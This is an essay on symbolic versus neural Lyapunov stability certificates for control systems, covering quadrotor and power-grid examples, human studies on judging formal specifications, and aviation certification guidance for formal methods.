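Both terms vanish if Ix = Iy, which is why Bouabdallah and colleagues assume a perfectly symmetrical cross. An engineer could easily read this as a requirement to build the frame symmetrically or risk instability. The formula even seems to give the rotor speed above which an asymmetrical frame becomes unstable. With the constants that Zou and colleagues used, but with Iy changed from 2 to 3, V rises at some states arbitrarily close to the equilibrium once the rotor speed Ω exceeds 49.

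The quadrotor has no such limit. Weight each square by the matching moment of inertia:

W = ½·[Ix·(x1² + x2²) + Iy·(x3² + x4²) + Iz·(x5² + x6²)].

The bracket in the first gyroscopic term becomes (Iy − Iz) + (Iz − Ix) + (Ix − Iy), which is always zero, and the two rotor terms cancel as well. With the same controller and a lever arm of length 1,

dW/dt = −k1·x2² − k2·x4² − k3·x6²,

where k1, k2 and k3 are the controller's damping gains. This holds for any moments of inertia and any rotor speed, and LaSalle's principle then gives convergence from every starting state of the model. W contains the true kinetic energy of rotation, and gyroscopic torques don't change that energy because they do no work.

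So the condition Ix = Iy came from the choice of V. The plain sum of squares did point to the right physical effect, and someone who asked why the terms cancelled could have found W. But someone who stopped at the first formula would have wrongly concluded that a quadrotor needs Ix = Iy to be stable. A condition that appears in dV/dt is sufficient for that particular proof, but showing that the system needs it requires finding an instability when it fails.

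### Sontag's formula

Advocates of symbolic certificates also argue that a known V helps people design controllers. In support, Zou and colleagues cite Sontag's *A 'universal' construction of Artstein's theorem on nonlinear stabilization* (1989). His result applies to systems of the form dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)·u and requires a control Lyapunov function, a V that some input can reduce at every state except the equilibrium.

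Let a be the rate at which V changes with no input, and let b be the extra rate per unit of input. Both are numbers that a computer can work out at the current state. Where b is zero the input has no effect on V, so a must already be negative. Elsewhere, Sontag sets

u = −( a + √(a² + b⁴) ) / b,

and u = 0 where b is zero. Substituting this into dV/dt = a + b·u gives −√(a² + b⁴), which is negative at every nonzero state.

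For example, the system dx/dt = x + u moves away from zero without control. With V = x²/2, we have a = x² and b = x, so the formula gives u = −(1 + √2)·x and the closed loop is dx/dt = −√2·x. For the input to remain continuous at the equilibrium, V must also satisfy a "small control property", which means that small inputs are enough to reduce V near the equilibrium.

None of this requires anyone to understand V. The program needs only the slopes of V at the current state, which it can get from a smooth neural network by the chain rule. The guarantee depends on a proof that the network is a control Lyapunov function. Lin and Sontag (1991) extended the method to limited inputs in *A Universal Formula for Stabilization with Bounded Controls*. If the input can't exceed 1 in size, V must satisfy a < |b| at every nonzero state. A verifier can check that inequality for a network as well as for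 a formula, except in the usual small ball around the origin.

Sontag's formula is therefore poor evidence for the value of readable certificates. The power network is better evidence, because reading dV/dt there gave a rule that covers a family of controllers, and training could then find the best one.

### One system, many functions

Every stable system has infinitely many Lyapunov functions, so the one a search returns depends partly on the search. Zou and colleagues' program stops at the first formula that passes its checks, and it can't use logarithms or division or generate constants directly. Six of the eleven formulas in the paper's main table are weighted sums of squared variables. The program returned the same sum of six squares for the quadrotor and for an unrelated polynomial system, so V alone can't distinguish them, and whatever a person learns about either system has to come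 from dV/dt.

A language model is biased toward certain kinds of formula. Fu and colleagues chose one partly because it has learned standard constructions from the literature, including quadratics and energy-like terms. If it proposes a function that resembles an energy, the resemblance may come from textbooks rather than from the system being studied.

It can also be useful to have many Lyapunov functions for one system, and *Lyapunov Functions Family Approach to Transient Stability Assessment* (2014) constructs a family of them for a single grid. In a linear system, each pattern of oscillation has its own energy, and any positive weighting of these energies gives a valid V. In a real grid, nonlinear effects move energy between the patterns, which narrows the choice of weights. Each function in the family still has parts that resemble kinetic and potential energy, but at most one function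 can be the physical energy. The region of attraction is a property of the system, so the solutions of Zubov's equation all have the same boundary, even though each choice of h gives a different solution.

Fixed numbers cause another problem. *Combining Neural Networks and Symbolic Regression for Analytical Lyapunov Function Discovery* criticizes neural certificates because people train them for one set of parameters, so they may not carry over to slightly different dynamics. Formulas found for one set of parameters have the same weakness. In the three-generator network, every inertia is 2 and every line strength is 1, and the search returned

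V = Σ ωi² + Σ (1 − cos(δi − δj)).

If each generator were 1% heavier, dV/dt would contain the extra term 0.0099·Σ (ωi − ωj)·sin(δi − δj), so V would rise whenever the generators drifted apart slowly enough. The heavier network would still be stable, but this formula would no longer prove it.

Replacing the 1 in front of ωi² by Mi/2 repairs the proof for every inertia. But the printed formula doesn't show that this is the right replacement, because the damping, the controller's gain and the line strengths also equal 1 in that experiment, and the coefficient could stand for any of them. A person who recognizes the energy in the formula would know to write Mi/2, but anyone else would have to repeat the search with different inertias and look for the pattern.

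### Looking at a neural certificate

People can study a neural V without reading its weights. If the system has two state variables, they can plot V as a surface, draw its level sets and colour the plane by dV/dt. *Combining Neural Networks and Symbolic Regression for Analytical Lyapunov Function Discovery* colours the plane this way for a robot following a line, and its plots show that the regions where V rises shrink during training. A plot of a finished certificate shows which starting states it covers and where V falls most slowly. An engineer may learn more from such a plot than from a formula like Fu and colleagues' opening example, whose dV/dt is hard to judge by eye.

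With more variables, a plot has to leave some out. A figure in the 2014 paper on families of Lyapunov functions shows a grid's energy against two angle differences, with the speeds set to zero. Kinetic energy is a separate term that is smallest at zero speed, so the figure gives the lowest energy for each pair of angle differences and shows the passes in the energy surface through which the grid could escape. A neural V usually has no such separation, so a program would have to minimize V over all the other variables at every point to draw the same plot.

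An engineer who only plots slices of dV/dt can miss a danger. The quadrotor has six variables, so there are 15 ways to plot two of them with the rest set to zero. The gyroscopic term proportional to x2·x4·x6 is zero on all 15 plots, whatever the moments of inertia, because each plot sets at least one of those three variables to zero. The engineer could inspect every plot without seeing that the three rotations interact, which is obvious from the formula for dV/dt.

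Sensitivity analysis works better with many variables. For a parameter such as inertia, a program can calculate how fast dV/dt changes with the parameter by multiplying the slopes of V by the resulting change in f. This is as easy for a network as for a formula, and it can rank parameters by how small a change in each would invalidate the certificate at a given state. It doesn't find the worst state, though, and sampling becomes less reliable as variables are added. The analysis also measures the fragility of the certificate, which can differ greatly from that of the system, as with the slightly heavier generators.

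A verifier can also treat the inertia as an extra variable and check a whole range at once, though this makes the problem larger. If it succeeds for inertias between 1.9 and 2.1, the engineer has a guarantee for that range, but no reason to expect stability at an inertia of 3. For the lossless network, the one-line general energy formula covers every positive inertia.

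## Experiments on whether people can judge a formal guarantee

An engineer who has proved stability for inertias between 1.9 and 2.1 still has to know that the real inertia lies in that range. A verifier can't check this, because it works only from the equations people give it. Researchers have tested how well people judge what a formal guarantee covers, but mostly with logical formulas and prediction models.

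### What a proof leaves people to judge

The system dx/dt = x + u from the previous section shows how much a correct proof can leave out. With u = −(1 + √2)·x and V = x²/2, dV/dt is −√2·x², so the closed loop is stable from every starting state. A program can prove this and a person can check it in one line. But the proof assumes that the equation is right, the input can be as large as the rule requires, the sensor is exact and the input acts without delay. The table varies one assumption at a time.

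| Suppose instead that | Then |
|---|---|
| the true equation is dx/dt = 3x + u | the state moves away from zero |
| the input can't exceed 1 in size | any state that starts beyond 1 moves away |
| the sensor reads 0.1 too high | the state settles at −0.17 |
| the input arrives 0.6 time units late | the state oscillates more and more widely |

Nothing in V or dV/dt warns the reader about any of these.

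Engineers can account for some disturbances and uncertainty about the system in the proof. Input-to-state stability extends Lyapunov's method to disturbances and noise, and *The First Open-Source Framework for Learning Stability Certificates from Data* (2025) recommends it for realistic conditions. *Physical AI* (2026) explains that robust control concerns whether stability persists across a specified family of systems and disturbances. Someone still has to specify the family, and the proof doesn't show that the real system belongs to it.

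People also have to judge whether the certified region contains the states in which the system will operate, and whether stability is the property they want. In the two-line system with no polynomial V, the path from (10, 10) reaches an x of about 8,100 before it returns, so a machine that breaks when x reaches 100 needs a different guarantee. *Neural Control and Certificate Repair via Runtime Monitoring* (2024) uses a Lyapunov function to prove that the system settles and a separate "barrier function" to prove that it avoids unsafe states.

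Verification means checking a system against its stated requirements, and validation means checking that it does what its users need. Mistakes in the requirements can be more dangerous than failures to meet them. Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), in *STL*, quote the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, who attributes virtually all accidents involving software to unsafe requirements.

### Sixty-two people and a game of capture the flag

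In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) gave 62 adults a task that resembles judging a certificate. The task used a grid game in which blue agents must fetch a flag and bring it home while keeping away from stationary red agents. Participants saw the starting positions and a specification in signal temporal logic (STL), a language for stating what must hold throughout a time interval or at least once during it. They had to decide whether every plan that obeys the specification wins the game.

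Suppose the rules require an agent to avoid red for the first 20 steps and to bring the flag home within 30. An agent could obey both rules and still run into red at step 25, so this specification is invalid.

Most participants were volunteers from the general public, and the researchers also invited people from formal-methods research groups. Each participant judged 30 of 60 cases and earned $0.67 for each correct answer. The possible answers were "valid", "invalid because no plan can obey the rules" and "invalid because some plan loses".

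On average, participants got 45% right, with a standard deviation of 20 points. Random guessing among the three answers would have given 33%. But half of the 60 specifications were valid, so a person who answered "valid" every time would have scored about 50%.

Participants tended to approve specifications. They were usually right about valid ones and usually wrong about those that allowed blue to lose, and both effects were large. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have stopped after finding one winning plan, although the question was about all plans. In a safety check, wrongly approving a specification is worse than wrongly rejecting one because it lets dangerous cases through.

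The researchers showed each specification as a raw formula, as indented English text or as a decision tree. People preferred the text, but they were not significantly more accurate with it. They were not significantly more accurate on simpler specifications either, although they tended to make more errors on the complex ones and the range was narrow (17 to 49 symbols).

Participants' confidence barely predicted whether they were right. They were more confident when they were right, but by less than a tenth of a standard deviation. The 13 participants who knew formal methods well were highly confident whether they were right or wrong. Participants more familiar with formal methods tended to score higher, but the correlation was only 0.28.

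Siu and colleagues also reviewed papers from 2012 to 2022 that mentioned temporal logic together with interpretability, explainability or transparency. They found 25 that claimed people could interpret formal specifications. Three of these cited social science research to support the claim, and none had tested it on anyone but its own authors.

The experiment was limited because all the participants were new to the task, the game was artificial, and a wrong answer cost them 67 cents. Siu and colleagues don't treat 45% as an estimate of how professionals would perform on real robots. The result is still strong evidence that a formula can be hard to judge even when each symbol has a definite meaning.

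### Making people look for examples

Hurley and colleagues, from the same laboratory at MIT, tried to improve performance by having people work through examples. Their 55 participants each judged ten specifications in a similar game. Two groups had to draw paths for the agent before answering. They needed three paths that obeyed the specification and won to call it valid, or one that obeyed it and lost to call it invalid. For one of these groups, a program also checked whether each path obeyed the rules.

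| Group | Correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Answered without drawing paths | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Drew paths | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Drew paths and got feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |

The differences in accuracy are not statistically significant. After the researchers excluded eight people who had given up, each group had only 13 to 15 members, so the study could easily have missed a real gain of ten points. The exercise did roughly double the time people spent.

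The average score was 65%, but this study had only two possible answers, so guessing would give 50%. The score therefore doesn't mean that people did better than in the earlier study. The tendency to approve invalid specifications did not clearly reappear.

Even 65% accuracy would be of little use in practice. Suppose one specification in ten is invalid, and a reviewer is right 65% of the time on valid and invalid specifications alike. Out of 100 specifications, the reviewer would reject 38, including only six or seven invalid ones, and would approve the other three or four invalid ones.

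The paths that people drew help explain their errors. In the group without feedback, about a third of the paths broke the rules. But when a specification was invalid, people who answered incorrectly were more likely to have drawn paths that obeyed it. They had found plans that won and concluded that all plans would, which is like testing V at a few hundred states and concluding that it decreases everywhere.

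One participant described a better approach, which was to imagine that the robot is trying to get caught and check whether the rules allow it. A verifier does much the same when it searches for a state where V rises. Hurley and colleagues suggest that software could show reviewers such borderline cases automatically, and that lawyers or forensic accountants, who are trained to find edge cases, might do better than logicians.

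### Reading a property and writing one

Someone has to write the property before anyone can check it, and writing seems to be harder than reading. *Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) studies linear temporal logic (LTL), a simpler relative of STL for describing the order of events. The project began after a roboticist made a mistake while introducing LTL in a talk, and neither the speaker nor the audience noticed.

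They asked people to translate short formulas into English and English sentences into formulas.

| Participants | Wrong when reading | Wrong when writing |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers who had used LTL | 15% | 28% |
| 11 students thinking aloud | 24% | 47% |

The most common mistake in writing formulas was leaving out "always", which made a rule meant to hold at all times apply only at one moment. When reading formulas, many people misunderstood "until". In LTL, "red until green" requires green to come on eventually, but half of the first group and nine of the eleven students in the last group gave answers that allowed green never to come on.

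These participants had all studied LTL, and when reading formulas they were right more often than the people in the STL experiments. Reading was also easier, because a translation involves one short formula and no search through possible plans. Siu and colleagues cite a similar pattern in a 2014 study by Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer, in which students learning the specification language Z recognised symbols correctly 89% of the time but interpreted incomplete operations correctly only 63%.

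An engineer who uses a Lyapunov function has less to specify, since textbooks define stability precisely. The risk of error is greater when the requirement combines several conditions, such as settling within ten seconds without exceeding a limit.

### Newer studies

Some recent work tries to avoid asking people to judge formulas. In *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026), the user judges example runs and a program infers the formula. In one example, the user accepts a run in which a robot picks up an object and then delivers it, rejects a run in which both happen at once, and adds in plain English that a delivery should follow a pickup. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) uses a language model to write the formula and a short explanation that links each part to the original requirement.

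A good interface can help people work with formal logic. *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) tested a tool that lets people with no training in logic build temporal-logic queries about a driving program's behavior. Participants mostly understood the queries and results, but some ignored the constraints on what happened between the start and end of a run, which resembles checking only part of a guarantee.

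Some other studies ask people to make predictions or give ratings rather than find faults. In *ReShap* (2026), 50 people looked at a decision tree that plays Ms. Pac-Man and predicted its next move. In *SpecSyn* (2026), 17 students with programming experience rated how well specifications captured what a program does. People can follow a decision tree or rate a specification highly without noticing that it is wrong. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (2025) measures computing time and memory instead of using human evaluators, because user studies are expensive.

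The survey behind *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* is the closest to a test of whether people can check V by eye. It used 1,000 randomly generated algebraic formulas, and some questions asked whether a formula is ever negative as one variable varies over an interval. Checking V requires answering the same question with all the variables varying at once.

### Does seeing inside a model help people catch its mistakes?

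*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments with 3,800 people in total. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model. Some saw the model's formula, which added $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot, while others saw only its predictions. Both groups saw the same predictions, so any difference in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

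People who saw a formula with two inputs were better at guessing what the model would predict, but no better at knowing when to follow its predictions. One of the apartments had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model's predicted price for it was far too high. In three of the four experiments, people who could see the formula corrected this price less than people who couldn't.

The other two results suggest why. The difference disappeared in the third experiment, where participants estimated every price themselves before they saw the model. It also disappeared in the fourth among participants who saw a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of rooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the visible numbers distracted people from the apartment itself.

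*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) makes the best-known case for readable models. Rudin objects to building a second model to explain a black box. If the explanation agrees with the black box 90% of the time, it is wrong 10% of the time, and the user can't tell when. She also denies that readable models must be less accurate. When her team predicted failures in New York's power grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%, and interpreting the results helped the team correct the data and discover false assumptions. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) describes her proposed rule that nobody should use a black box for a high-stakes decision without proving that no readable model is about as accurate.

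The experiments with apartment prices don't refute this. The participants were members of the public trying to price apartments, whereas Rudin's team was looking for problems in its data. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues did use the formula to find a fault. They saw from the coefficients that extra bathrooms would inflate the price, and designed the three-bathroom apartment on that basis. An engineer auditing a certificate is more like these researchers than like their participants, which favours formulas, provided the engineer is actively looking for a fault.

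Rudin's objection to explanations applies less to neural certificates. A proof about a neural V concerns the network itself and isn't an approximation of it, and a small program can recheck the proof if the verifier has produced a log. Her rule would also be hard to apply here, because the engineer would have to show that no readable V certifies a region of similar size, and a failed search for a formula doesn't prove that.

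### Students looking for Lyapunov functions

The only human test located that uses actual Lyapunov functions asked people to find them. Alfarano and colleagues gave 25 first-year master's students in mathematics, who were taking a course on the subject, three polynomial systems each, with two or three variables, and 30 minutes for all three. The students solved seven of the 75 problems (9.33%), while the best transformer solved 84% of the test set the problems came from.

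Ten minutes per system is very little. The transformer could also make 50 guesses for each system and had a verifier to pick out a correct one. And the test set contained only systems that SOSTOOLS can solve, so a student with that program would have had a good chance of solving all three.

We can learn almost nothing about auditing from the score. Finding a V for Mitrai and Tang's main test system requires a student to think of x1² + 4x2², while checking that function only requires differentiating it and seeing that the two mixed terms cancel, so many of the students who failed to find a V could probably have checked one.

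### How far the results apply to a Lyapunov audit

A brief literature search found no experiment on engineers auditing Lyapunov functions, though one may exist. The studies of logic and price models are therefore the closest evidence, and they apply better to some parts of an audit than to others.

The experiments apply least to the algebra. An engineer computes dV/dt by a fixed routine, and a colleague or a computer algebra program can repeat every line. The participants who judged STL specifications had no such routine and had to imagine what an agent might do, so their 45% can't be used to estimate how often an engineer would make a mistake in deriving −0.2·x2² for the pendulum. But when the algebra ends in an expression with no obvious sign, as in Fu and colleagues' opening example, the engineer also has to look for exceptions among infinitely many states, and could stop, as the participants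 did, after a few that look fine.

The results probably apply best to judging a guarantee's assumptions. To decide whether a region covers a robot's use, or whether a delay matters, an engineer has to think of situations that the formula doesn't mention. The published formulas checked by hand are consistent with this. Their algebra was mostly right, and several of the problems were in what the papers claimed to have proved, such as a box given as the valid region although paths can leave it. This is weak evidence about how well people audit, because nobody knows how many faults authors and reviewers caught before publication.

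A readable V might even make the assumptions easier to overlook. An engineer who has just confirmed that the sines cancel may feel that they have checked the certificate, and never ask about the sensor. The experiments on apartment prices suggest that an easy precaution is to write down the required region, the delays and the input limits before looking at V. Nobody seems to have tested this precaution on certificates.

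A direct test could give control engineers a set of closed loops with certificates, half of which contain a planted fault in the algebra, the region or the model. Some engineers would get a formula for V, and others would get a neural V with a verifier's report. Researchers would count the faults each group found and the sound certificates it rejected. They would report results separately for each kind of fault, because formulas might help engineers find faults in the algebra but not in the region or the model.

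### What aviation guidance asks a reviewer to examine

Aircraft certification separates proving that software meets its requirements from setting those requirements. *Proposed Formal Methods Supplement for RTCA DO 178C* (2011), a set of slides, describes the older software guidance DO-178B as covering verification but not validation. System requirements, including safety requirements, come from another part of the process. DO-178B mentioned formal methods only as an "alternate method", and the applicant had to persuade the certification authority to accept them.

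RTCA's *Formal Methods Supplement to DO-178C and DO-278A* (2011), known as DO-333, replaced this with specific guidance on how the objectives change when developers use formal methods for software in aircraft or air traffic management. Cofer and Miller (2014) worked through three examples for NASA in *Formal methods case studies for DO-333*. NASA's *DO 333 case studies* describes the examples as an aid to both applicants and certification authorities.

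The reviewer may have to examine the tool as well as the proof. NASA's *DO 330 case studies RC* describes how the aerospace company Rockwell Collins simulated the qualification of Kind 2, a program that checks whether a system's design meets its requirements. If developers prove a property of the source code, they also have to show that it holds for the compiled program that runs on the aircraft.

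For a learned controller with a Lyapunov certificate, a reviewer following this approach would ask for evidence that the verifier is reliable and that the onboard program implements the controller used in the proof. The aircraft's equations and the required region would be given in the system requirements, so the people responsible for those requirements would check them.
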